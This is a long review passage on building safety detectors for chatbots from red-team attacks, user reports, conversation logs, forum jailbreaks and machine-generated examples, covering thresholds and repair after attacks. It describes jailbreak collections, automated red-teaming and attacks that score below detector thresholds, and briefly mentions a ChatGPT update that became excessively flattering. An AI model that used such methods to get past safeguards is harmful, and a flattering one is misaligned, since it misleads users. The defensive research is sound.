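Red-teaming still has no standard procedure. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods. People carried out 38 of them and programs the rest. The people ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals and security practitioners, and worked for between half an hour and two weeks. Some received a fixed payment, some competed for prizes, and others responded to an appeal to help make AI safer. Their instructions typically opened with the objective and often set out what the testers must not do. Some organisations publish their instructions in full, others withhold them to prevent misuse, and some reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

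The researchers tested whether the wording matters by rewriting five real sets of instructions, including those of Ganguli and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, into 45 versions. They gave each version to the same AI attacker and collected 22,500 attacks on five models.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of the harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
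| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad / intermediate / very specific target | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than the number of attacks suggests. Rewriting a set of instructions didn't change whether it included examples or definitions, so each of those comparisons is based on five original sets, which differed in many other ways. The effect of specificity is better established, because the researchers varied it deliberately, but it differed between harms. For physical harm, the success rate fell as targets became more specific, from 14.6% to 13.1% and then 12.5%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the intermediate level but rose to 22.7% for the most specific targets. All of the attackers were programs, and people may well react differently. A definition of harm that leads an AI to hold back might help a person label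 consistently, but the experiment didn't test this.

Still, instructions probably have some effect on red teamers, so Feffer and colleagues sensibly conclude that if an exercise turns up few examples of some harm, the instructions may be the reason. This could well explain why requests for code were missing from Anthropic's exercise. Ganguli and colleagues considered mentioning such attacks in the instructions, but kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity.

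Companies are also seeking outside help with red-teaming. In July 2026 Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced an External Red Team Alliance, arguing that no internal team can have all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills needed. The alliance includes a network of specialists who join in red-teaming where Microsoft's own staff lack the expertise. It also includes gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on what they study. NYU (2026) put the gift to one of its research groups at $25,000, which is helpful but will not pay for many experts' time. Microsoft is also working with the US government's AI standards centre on shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026). Common procedures would make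 it easier to combine examples from different red teams, which may currently define harm quite differently.

### The strain on red-teamers

Somebody has to write these attacks and read the replies. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on what this does to people, and compared red-teaming with content moderation, which means reviewing material that users post online. The evidence on moderators is also limited. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) measured their mental health with established questionnaires and, in the United States, with clinical interviews. It concluded that the work may put some of them at greater risk, but couldn't show that the work was the cause, because nobody had assessed them before they started.

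Red-teamers also have to think up the harmful material themselves and keep prompting until the model produces it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this can cause them a distinct kind of harm, and looks for remedies in the practices of actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect in 20 participants, who reported more distress after the task than before it. The average increase was slightly larger than one standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a large effect. Negative emotions rose by nearly as much. Participants also thought less well of their group's standing, although their own self-esteem didn't change measurably. Five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or shame. Yet 14 said 45 minutes was too short, and many felt they were protecting others like themselves. With so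 few people and no comparison group, the study can't show how common such reactions are. Attacking a prejudice against oneself is also probably harder than most red-teaming.

These reactions occurred despite precautions. The researchers warned applicants about the content and excluded seven who showed signs of trauma. People trained in counselling psychology watched for distress during the session, which included a break with a breathing exercise and ended with a debriefing. Anyone could stop early and still receive full pay. Participants could ask for free counselling for a week afterwards, and none reported lasting distress.

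Ganguli and colleagues reported more positive findings. The people who reviewed attacks rated "upset" at an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and some said the work was fun. But the survey was voluntary, and its 49 responses came from 15 people whose answers went to the company that paid them. These reviewers were also better protected than most of the attackers. Anthropic paid them by the hour, gave them a shared chat channel with its researchers and let them preview conversations and skip them. The attackers on Mechanical Turk got warnings and advice to take breaks, but their pay depended on how many conversations they finished. Paying attackers by the hour would probably have reduced both the pressure on them and their use of templates.

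Other protections make the data worse. Anthropic told attackers to choose only topics they could tolerate, and NAVER let annotators change roles or stop at any time. Both were right to do so, but people are likely to avoid the most disturbing topics, so a collection built this way will have fewer examples of them.

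## What do ordinary users' conversations and reports add?

Ordinary users show what people actually ask a chatbot, which red-teamers have to guess. The evidence comes from the reports users file, the ratings they give, the conversations operators sample from their logs, and the jailbreak attempts some users post on forums. Different people choose the examples in each of these sources, so each source misses different harmful queries.

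| Source | Who picks the example | What is mostly missing | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Someone who objects to a reply | Misuse that succeeded | The reporter agrees, but may not be the person who wrote the query |
| Ratings | A user reacting to a reply | The reason for the rating | Rating one reply can hand over the whole conversation |
| Sampled logs | The operator, at random or with a detector | Whatever the sampling method overlooks | Usually the terms of service, with opt-outs that have exceptions |
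| Forum posts | The poster, then voters and researchers | Attempts that people keep to themselves | The poster made it public, but not for this purpose |

### Reports

According to OpenAI's help page on reporting, a ChatGPT user reports a message by pressing thumbs-down, the same button used for ratings, and choosing "Safety or Legal concern" from a list of issues. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* adds that people can report a shared conversation without signing in, so the reporter may not have taken part in it. Relatives also report harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a study of 185 accounts of harm, had a separate form for second-hand accounts, which asked whether the writer was a parent, sibling or partner of the person affected.

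Reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points to aviation and health care, where reporting systems have long brought in information that might never have surfaced otherwise. But people report what bothers them. If someone gets a convincing phishing email from a chatbot and sends it to a thousand strangers, the sender has no reason to report it, and the strangers who might object don't know that a chatbot wrote it.

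Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives 10,000 harmful replies in a month, 9,000 to people who wanted them and 1,000 to people who found them upsetting. If 5% of the upset users report the reply and none of the others do, the operator receives 50 reports, all from the smaller group. Training data drawn from those reports would include none of the queries that led to 90% of the harmful replies.

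Users' reports fit this pattern. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), which studied the risks that users reported across several chatbots, describes how the chatbots' output harmed users' state of mind and behaviour. In one case, ChatGPT produced stereotyped content that hurt a user with cancer. Nobody can tell from such reports how much misuse went unreported. The reports are also poorly suited to detectors that read only queries, because the user may have asked something innocent, but they should be more useful for detectors that read replies.

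Someone also has to check the reporter's label. OpenAI's reviewers sometimes find a different violation from the one reported, and sometimes find none and close the case, according to the company's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. A closed case could still be a good training example, since it is harmless but looked harmful to at least one person. OpenAI doesn't say whether it keeps closed cases for training.

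Users may stop reporting if nothing seems to happen. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old in Dublin in September 2025 and reported 20 ChatGPT replies about self-harm and eating disorders. Within two weeks they had received one answer, which didn't identify the report it was about. OpenAI may have used the other 19 reports without replying, so the test is better evidence of what reporting is like for users than of what the company learned. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, users of Gemini, Mistral and Claude also complained that their feedback went unanswered.

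### Ratings

A rating takes less effort than a report but is harder to interpret. A thumbs-down may mean that the reply was wrong, rude, dangerous or too long, or that the model refused. Developers trying to reduce false alarms can learn from thumbs-downs on refusals of harmless queries, but they have to read the conversations to distinguish these from the ratings of attackers whose harmful queries were refused.

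User reports may also under-represent serious harm. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on them. When products listed problems for users to choose from, the list always covered quality, such as accuracy or tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some products put those options a level further down.

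The researchers, who worked with eBay, also watched 13 of its users try a prototype. Participants readily used the thumbs ratings when a reply was unhelpful. When the problem seemed more serious, some looked for a reporting option or customer support instead. The sample was small and limited to eBay users, but it seems plausible that a thumbs-down feels like the wrong response to something dangerous.

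Training directly on ratings has already gone wrong once. Frik and colleagues recount that a 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and that OpenAI identified a training signal based partly on thumbs ratings as one of the causes. That signal trained the chatbot, not a detector, but a detector's developers would face the same problem because people reward replies they like. A user who asks for a phishing email and gets one may well give it a thumbs-up.

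### ToxicChat

An operator that samples its own logs doesn't have to rely on users to report problems. OpenAI did this when it used active learning on production traffic, but outside researchers can rarely see such logs. An early exception came from a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled the first messages that users sent it between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They removed noise, personal information and the few messages that weren't in English, which left 10,166 exchanges.

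Four of the researchers labelled the messages as toxic or not. On a trial set of 720, they agreed 96% of the time. To save work, they then ran 7,599 messages through Perspective, an existing toxicity detector, and accepted the 4,668 that scored below about 0.04 out of 1 as harmless without reading them. In the trial, this shortcut would have missed one toxic message in 48. They read the rest, labelled another 2,756 by hand, and used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had overlooked. About 7.1% of the final collection was toxic, and 1.75% consisted of jailbreak attempts, which they labelled separately.

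The team trained detectors on half of the collection and tested on the other half. The table gives percentages, except for the F1 scores.

| Detector | F1 | Recall | Precision | Jailbreak attempts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ToxicChat | 72.1 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 83.5 |
| Trained on six older datasets combined | 42.7 | 37.2 | 50.2 | 5.1 |
| ToxDectRoberta | 34.6 | 22.4 | 75.9 | 8.1 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 20.6 | 11.7 | 84.3 | 10.5 |
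| HateBERT | 11.6 | 77.3 | 6.3 | 60.5 |
| Perspective | 5.3 | 2.7 | 90.9 | 1.2 |

HateBERT and ToxDectRoberta were research detectors built from social-media text. HateBERT's precision was lower than if it had flagged every message, and ToxDectRoberta missed more than three quarters of the toxic messages. People on social media mostly state their views, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic request can be polite. Of the six older datasets, ConvAbuse, a collection of abuse aimed at conversational AI, gave the best results by itself. Its F1 of 51.6 was higher than that of all six combined, which suggests that the setting matters more than the amount of text, although the ConvAbuse score varied a lot between training runs.

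The gain from 42.7 to 72.1 is large, but the training and test halves came from the same website in the same two weeks, which favours the detector trained on ToxicChat. It would probably have done worse on another service. The jailbreak column is based on only about 90 test examples. "Toxic" is also narrower than "harmful", since a polite question about making a weapon may contain nothing offensive. The scores for OpenAI's service and Perspective are for the 2023 versions and are weak evidence about current detectors. The lasting result is that text from the wrong setting is a poor substitute for real queries, which Markov and colleagues also found with OpenAI's traffic.

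People used the Vicuna demo anonymously and didn't sign anything, but a notice on the site warned that the service collected conversations and might distribute them. Lin and colleagues did all the labelling themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers, because the messages might still have contained some personal information.

### WildChat as a sample of ordinary traffic

WildChat is about a hundred times larger. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models through a public website to users who accepted a data collection agreement and then separately confirmed that the researchers could publish or share their data. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages from about 205,000 internet addresses. They removed names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced each address with a code that still allows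 researchers to link conversations that probably came from one person.

OpenAI's moderation service and an open detector called Detoxify each scored every message. At least one of them flagged 10.46% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. The researchers read examples that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic, so a developer who relied on one detector would miss many toxic messages. Nearly 89% of what OpenAI's service flagged was sexual. It flagged 0.05% for self-harm, close to the rates OpenAI has published for its own traffic.

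WildChat represents normal use only partly, although researchers often treat it as if it did so fully. Zhao and colleagues warn that the site's host attracts people who work in computing, that users shared the link on Reddit, and that anonymity may have drawn people who wanted to say things they would avoid under their own names. How contributors are recruited can greatly affect what a collection contains. OpenAI's service flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had chosen to share. The two collections differ in other ways, but part of the gap probably arises because few people are likely to publish their own attempts at misuse.

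Researchers therefore tend to clean WildChat before using it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of everyday use, excluded conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit before sampling 100,000 English ones. That is reasonable for studying ordinary failures, but harmless training examples taken from the cleaned set would lack many of the borderline cases that cause false alarms. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in its later traffic, apparently from activity that wasn't conversation, and uses nothing after August 2024.

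### Attempts posted on forums

Some users publish their jailbreaks. *Do Anything Now* (2023) describes collecting them from Reddit, Discord, websites and existing datasets. The researchers found candidates mainly through posters' tags, but they included every post from one Reddit community devoted to jailbreaking. A tag reflects only the poster's opinion of the text. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues judged the labels in the resulting dataset inaccurate and relabelled its jailbreaks by hand.

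Piet and colleagues also drew on a website where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked. They sampled jailbreaks in proportion to their votes on a given day, to imitate how popular methods spread. Many posts were reusable templates without a harmful query, so the researchers had to add one. The collection has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so a forum collection goes out of date quickly.

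Popular posts cover much of what ordinary users try. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of ones circulating online, and the seven most common together appeared nearly 10,000 times. Forums reveal much less about people who invent a method and keep it secret, perhaps because publishing it would help the company block it.

Piet and colleagues took their harmless queries from WildChat, which they describe as limited to benign chats, but it also contains thousands of known jailbreaks. A developer who labelled a raw sample of WildChat as harmless would therefore teach the detector to let some attacks pass.

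### What companies say about training detectors

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of 28 policy documents from six chatbot developers, found that all six trained AI systems on users' chats. This doesn't show whether they also train detectors on those chats, and companies vary in how plainly they say whether they do.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the answers published with it, last updated in August 2026, are the most explicit about using chats and feedback for safety. They give "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of how Google uses chat data to protect people, and state that feedback helps Google "detect and avoid unsafe requests or responses in the future".

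In the consumer version of *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic reserves the right to use flagged conversations for "training models for use by our Safeguards team", which very likely includes detectors. A separate Anthropic notice on model training lists conversations that users submitted as feedback among its data sources, and lists tools that spot harmful content among the things it builds from such data. User ratings may therefore help train its detectors as well.

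OpenAI is less clear about whether it trains detectors on users' conversations and reports. *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says users' content helps improve its models' "general capabilities and safety" but doesn't mention detectors. Its EU report for 2025 describes how staff handle reports but doesn't say whether those reports become training data. An earlier EU filing calls human investigation and reporting "an important means of detection", but this refers to finding violations, not training on them. OpenAI did use production traffic to train the moderation detector that Markov and colleagues describe. It would be surprising if it had stopped, but these documents don't confirm that it continues.

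None of these policies includes the number of training examples that come from reports, ratings or flagged conversations. The clearest recent case is Reflection AI's detector for cyber misuse. Alfano and colleagues write that it was trained partly on conversations from deployment, but they don't mention user reports as a source.

### Privacy and its exceptions

Companies often make a safety exception to users' privacy choices. Anthropic's consumer users can decline to have their chats used for training, but the company may still use conversations that its systems flag. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. It removes ordinary deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. Google users can switch off the setting that saves their activity, but the company still keeps new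 chats for 72 hours and may have people review them to protect users and the public. If a user sends feedback with the setting off, Google also receives up to 24 hours of their recent chats.

Business customers get stronger protection than consumers because Anthropic doesn't train on their conversations by default. An employee who rates a reply or reports a bug permits training on that conversation, though an administrator can switch ratings off. Detectors trained on user data therefore probably learn more from consumers than from companies, even though they may have to work for both.

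Some customers had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required them to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models. Anthropic says this is because some attacks show up only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one prompt. By default its staff can't read the stored conversations, and only a few approved reviewers can open one, for example after an automated system has flagged it. The policy describes this as safety work and doesn't say whether the conversations may be used to train detectors.

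## How does a small seed set become a working detector?

A seed set from a red team or from user reports is usually too small and repetitive to train on directly. The developer has to remove duplicates, label what is left, and add variations and harmless look-alikes before training a detector. The developer then chooses a threshold, deploys the detector and starts collecting its mistakes. For example, suppose the seed set for a general chatbot contains the message "Write me a fake doctor's note so I can skip work on Friday". The request is mild, but the operator's policy forbids forged documents.

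### Removing duplicates and assigning labels

The seed set may well contain near-copies, such as the same message with "dentist's" in place of "doctor's", because paid attackers sometimes fill in templates. A simple way to find near-copies is to divide the number of distinct words two messages share by the number of distinct words in the two together. These two messages share 12 words out of 14, which gives 0.86, so a developer who allows no pair above 0.8 would keep only one. If both stayed, this kind of request would count twice in training. Worse, one copy might end up in the training data and the other in the test data, which would inflate the detector's test score because it had already seen nearly the same message.

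Removing duplicates can shrink a dataset so much that its advertised size is a poor guide to how much a detector can learn from it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, trained a detector for questions about finance, medicine and law partly on other groups' datasets. When they removed duplicates, a public safety dataset called Aegis 2.0 fell from 30,007 prompts to 21,734, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF fell from 42,537 to 6,427, a loss of 85%. HH-RLHF consists of comparisons between replies, and one conversation can supply several, so the same prompt probably appeared many times.

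Next the developer gives each message a category from the policy, such as fraud, and a label, such as harmful. Choi and colleagues used three language models from different companies for this. Each model generated an explanation of the text and then chose one of 13 harm categories or "unharmful", and the team kept the text only if at least two models made the same choice. If one model filed the doctor's note under fraud and the others picked two other harms, the team would discard the note, although all three models had chosen a harm category. The rule removed only 4.8% of the examples that the team had generated for the three fields. Requiring agreement produces clean labels, but the discarded texts are probably the confusing ones, and a detector that never trains on such texts may handle them badly.

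### One set of attacks, many models

Many developers borrow a seed set instead of collecting one, and many safety projects have reused the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues published. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used them for an early detector built on a large language model. The team kept only the first human message from each conversation and had a Llama model write new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. In-house red-teamers then labelled the message and the reply separately in each of the 13,997 pairs.

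The red-teamers judged 7,228 of the opening messages safe, so a developer who labelled every opening message harmful would have been wrong about more than half of them. Of the harmful messages, 3,915 were about planning crimes, but only 166 were about guns and other illegal weapons and 89 about suicide and self-harm. Inan and colleagues set aside a random quarter of the pairs for testing. That leaves about 22 self-harm messages in the test, so one extra miss would lower the measured recall for that category by more than four percentage points. Keeping only first messages makes labelling simpler, but it discards every attack that began innocently and became harmful later.

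Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *AURORA-M*, made the same cut, but to train a multilingual language model to answer safely. They read through the first requests by hand and dropped those outside a list of high-risk categories, such as cyberattacks, illegal acts and privacy violations. They based the list on a 2023 US executive order on AI. The doctor's note would presumably have stayed in as an illegal act. But the list doesn't mention discrimination or hate speech, the most common topics among the attacks that Anthropic's reviewers had tagged, so the filter probably removed many of those. The team then added requests made from templates that combined lists of verbs with lists of objects, and removed near-duplicates. It ended up with about 5,000 requests, each with a safe answer that volunteers had checked.

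Anthropic's attacks are still in use. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a detector trained partly on Russian text, lists them among the sources of the detector's 464,092 training examples. Its developers generated only 1.14% of the examples with a language model and kept the sources' own labels for the rest. The data carry 19,551 different source tags, so checking how every source defined "harmful" would be a very large job.

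*GLiGuard* (2026) relies on a single public dataset, WildGuardTrain, and leaves its human labels unchanged. The only addition was to have GPT-4.1 sort the harmful items into 14 kinds of harm and 11 kinds of attack. Choi and colleagues instead combined many sources. About 65% of their training set came from general sources, including crowdworkers' attacks, user conversations from WildChat and jailbreaks from forums. Reusing existing data saves a lot of work, but it also means adopting definitions of harm that someone else wrote for another product.

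### Expanding the set

The developer now has one copy of the doctor's-note request and wants the detector to recognise similar requests. Developers usually have a language model write variations, as in this invented example.

| How the text was made | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Write me a fake doctor's note so I can skip work on Friday | Harmful |
| Paraphrase | I'm not ill but I need something for my boss that looks like it's from a clinic | Harmful |
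| Translation | Écris-moi un faux certificat médical pour vendredi | Harmful |
| New case | Make a reference letter from a landlord I never had | Harmful |
| Look-alike | What does a doctor's note need to include for sick pay? | Harmless |
| Look-alike | Write a scene where a teenager gets caught with a fake doctor's note | Harmless |

The look-alikes are essential because a detector trained only on the first four rows could learn that any mention of a doctor's note is harmful, and it would then flag employees who are really ill. Variations also need checking, because a small change of wording can make the label wrong. For example, a paraphrase that drops the word "fake" turns the request into one that a doctor's receptionist might make.

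Machine-written text also looks "too clean", according to *HaloGuard 1.0*. Its grammar is uniform and its requests are unusually explicit, so a detector may learn to recognise the generator's style instead of the harm. HaloGuard's developers had their generator copy the length, tone and vocabulary of realistic messages and use the same style for harmful and harmless examples. The request for a doctor's note might then read "need a sick note for fri, make it look legit", alongside an equally sloppy but harmless question about sick pay.

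*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which covers detectors for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), uses 74 open models to write prompts, so no single model's habits should dominate the data. Each model receives a description of a risk and writes pairs of prompts, one risky and the other a harmless look-alike. The developers then vary existing seeds, expand the set into other languages and verify the results.

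How much generated text a detector needs depends on what text the developer already has. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish detector whose set of 26,248 examples included only 1,294 machine-written ones. About nine tenths of the set was existing text, so the developers phrased every synthetic example as an instruction to an AI model, which is what a detector receives in use.

### Having one model attack another

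Paraphrases and translations stay close to the seed, whereas automated red teaming can turn up attacks that nobody has thought of. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. In the main experiment, the attacking model wrote 500,000 questions from a one-line prompt, and the classifier flagged 18,444 (3.7%) of the target chatbot's replies as offensive.

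The classifier behind this result still learned what counts as offensive from people. Its training data, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains conversations in which Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers goaded chatbots, along with the workers' labels. At this scale, if the classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless replies, nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 failures would be false alarms. Perez and colleagues recommend having other classifiers or people check a classifier's findings when it raises many false alarms.

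Most of these questions would be of little use for training a detector that reads only queries. Only about 2% of them were offensive in themselves, compared with 36% of the opening questions that the human attackers wrote.

The team also trained the attacking model to do better through reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for each attempt and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward was

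reward = −log(1 − *r*),

where *r* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. An *r* of 0.5 earned 0.69 and an *r* of 0.99 earned 4.6, so training strongly favoured questions that drew clearly offensive replies. More than 40% of the questions now succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The model had found one idea that worked and kept repeating it, and a detector trained on the results would have learned little else.

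Training penalized the model for straying from its earlier way of writing, and a somewhat larger penalty reduced the repetition. Its questions were then about as varied as those of the paid attackers, and about as likely to draw an offensive reply. An attacker that supplies training data therefore needs to be measured on variety as well as success rate.

### Starting from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reversed the usual order by starting with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a detector should flag and what it should let through. For chemical weapons, the harmful list included acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list included common medicines and school chemistry. A model that had not been trained to refuse wrote queries for all the categories, and then harmful and harmless replies. Another model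 removed accidental refusals.

The team then translated and paraphrased the examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them, sometimes several at once. These techniques changed the form of the queries but not their subject, which came from the rules. Given a rule against forged medical documents, for example, the generator could have written the doctor's-note request before any user sent it.

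The harmless list also included harmful things unrelated to chemical weapons, such as creating a fake ID. A chemical weapons detector would therefore learn that the fake doctor's note is harmless, although it is labeled harmful in the general chatbot's set. A developer who reused the chemical weapons data without reading the labeling rules would also carry over the harmless label.

Adding examples from the harmless list improved the detectors' robustness by more than 40%, even though the detectors without them had trained on a fixed pool of other harmless text. Sharma and colleagues think these examples probably help the detector tell where the boundary between harmless and harmful queries lies. If a detector reliably gives harmless queries low scores, the operator can lower the threshold and catch more attacks without raising more false alarms.

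Automated red teaming played only a small part in this system. Many of the machine-written attacks drew answers that strayed from the forbidden question, and training on these made the detector worse, so the team began keeping an attack only if the answer overlapped enough with what an unguarded model would say to the original question. The team also added roughly as many harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects. Together, the attacks and harmless questions generally made up less than 2% of the training data. The team left them out of the training data for the chemical-weapons detectors because the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels less reliable.

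### Training the detector

A language model needs little change to become a detector. Inan and colleagues trained one to read a policy and a conversation and answer "safe" or "unsafe". They used the probability that the first word is "unsafe" as the score. The doctor's note might score 0.85. In some training examples, they removed the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe". This was meant to teach the model to apply whatever policy it is given, so that another operator could supply a different one.

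A detector that reads replies as they appear has a harder job, because the label describes the whole reply and the detector has to judge an unfinished one. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict the final label after every token. An application that has stopped a reply can't take the decision back, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, however, since only one token in each reply then affects the learning. The team combined the two:

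training score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far.

The weight ω started at 0 and reached 1 three quarters of the way through training.

The final label causes another problem when two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the score of the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues met this problem in 2026 when they trained a small detector that reads the guarded model's internal activity. They weighted each token in proportion to exp(*z*), where *z* is a raw score that is positive when the detector rates harm as more likely than not. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so harmless openings hardly affect the training. They also averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not be enough to stop a reply.

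### Setting the thresholds

If the operator sets the threshold at 0.8, a detector that scores the doctor's note 0.85 will flag it. Anthropic's teams chose their thresholds using several collections, including OR-Bench, which tests whether a system refuses harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Detector | Collection | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 pair | WildChat, longer conversations | At most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than without detectors |
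| 2025 pair | WildChat, single messages | At most 5% false positives |
| 2025 pair | OR-Bench | At most 5 percentage points more false positives than without detectors |
| 2026 first stage | Internal red-team examples | Flag the vast majority |
| 2026 second stage | WildChat | Flag 0.1% when used alone |

For the 2025 pair, Sharma and colleagues chose the setting that caught the most jailbreak attempts while meeting all three limits. The 2026 system has two thresholds because its stages make different kinds of mistake. If the first stage misses an attack, nothing else will catch it, but a false alarm only sends the exchange on to the second stage. It therefore makes sense to tune the first stage on attacks and the second on ordinary conversations. If the first stage caught 98% of attacks and the second 90%, the whole system would catch between 88% and 90%, depending on how much their misses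 overlapped.

WildChat is convenient because anyone can use it, but it differs from the traffic the detector will face. Cunningham and colleagues tuned several systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and these flagged between 0.04% and 0.07% of production traffic. That was less than intended, so fewer users were affected, but on another company's product the same tuning could flag more than intended. The first stage has a similar limitation, since a threshold that catches nearly all of the company's red-team examples may do worse on attacks its red team never tried.

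Cunningham and colleagues tested the small detector on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. Separating the data by person is sensible, because a detector could otherwise score well by recognising the habits of a few prolific attackers.

### Repairing a detector after an attack

Once the detector is in service, somebody will probably find a way of asking for the doctor's note that scores below the threshold. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a developer can learn from catching a few such successes. They tested several repair methods against six attack strategies, using as few as one successful example of each strategy. For each strategy, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations that kept the example's style but changed the harmful goal. For the doctor's note, it would reuse the successful wording to ask for fake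 payslips, references and so on.

Retraining the detector on the imitations, together with harmless queries from WildChat, worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants the researchers had deliberately altered by a factor of more than 15. Another method, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, did well against the same kind of attack but lost much more of its effect against the variants.

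The team reset the retrained detector's threshold to keep the refusal rate the same, so the gain did not come simply from blocking more queries. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this result looks better than it should because the harmless queries used for training and testing both came from WildChat.

The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers retrained the detector on only the observed examples, repeated to make the training set equally large, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time. It mattered less which model wrote the imitations. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest cut the attack success rate by about 40%, with uneven improvement in between.

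These are remarkable gains from so few examples, but the researchers already had successful attacks to work from, whereas a real operator has the difficult job of noticing them. The altered variants also closely resembled the observed attacks, so the factor of 15 is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an entirely new method. Peng and colleagues add that fixing a detector after an attack may not be enough where a single harmful answer can do great damage. An operator can tolerate a few forged doctor's notes while it retrains the detector, but not working instructions for a weapon.

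False alarms can go back into the training data in the same way. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false alarms by finding the subjects a detector wrongly flagged, adding them to the harmless rules and retraining. If the doctor's-note detector kept flagging questions about sick pay, its developer could add sick pay to those rules.

### Found examples or written rules?

Written rules are most useful where real examples are scarce or dangerous to collect. A developer who wants to detect requests about nerve agents doesn't have to wait for someone to send one. The rules are also quick to change, and anyone who reads them can see what the detector is supposed to catch. Sharma and colleagues also chose not to rely on found attacks because, when they used successful attacks to train harmful behaviour out of a language model, the training didn't reliably carry over to other settings,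 for example from ordinary text to code.

Found examples are most useful for covering what rule writers fail to foresee, including how people actually write. The closest thing to a direct comparison is OpenAI's experiment on detecting self-harm content, in which production samples improved the detector far more than synthetic ones did. GPT-3 wrote those synthetic examples, and current models would surely write better ones, but they have apparently not removed the need for real text. HaloGuard's developers, who also work from written rules, still had to copy the style of realistic messages, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to production traffic could improve their detectors.

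This evidence suggests that rules are the better starting point for a narrow danger that experts can describe, such as chemical weapons, and that found examples are better for harms that depend on tone and circumstances, such as self-harm. Most developers can use both. Anthropic's 2026 system generates its training data from rules but still relies on red-team examples to set its first threshold and to test the system.

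Developers can also turn a failure into a rule, and Sharma and colleagues advise updating the constitution whenever tests reveal a weakness. Suppose users keep getting requests for fake landlord references past the doctor's-note detector. Its developer could widen the rule on forged medical notes to cover all forged documents, and the generator would then also write requests for fake payslips, even if no user has sent one yet. The users' messages would still be worth keeping for the tests because they show how people really ask.

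## Which practices of white-hat security testing were carried over, and where does the comparison fail?

A jailbreak can become training data for a detector only if the person who found it had permission to look, recorded it and reported it to somebody who could act on it. Security testers have routines for all three steps, which AI developers have adopted unevenly.

| Practice | For a software flaw | For harmful content | In regular use for content? |
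|---|---|---|---|
| Written authorisation | The owner permits the attack in writing | A contract or a programme's terms lift the ban on seeking harmful replies | Yes for hired teams and bounty participants, often not for other outsiders |
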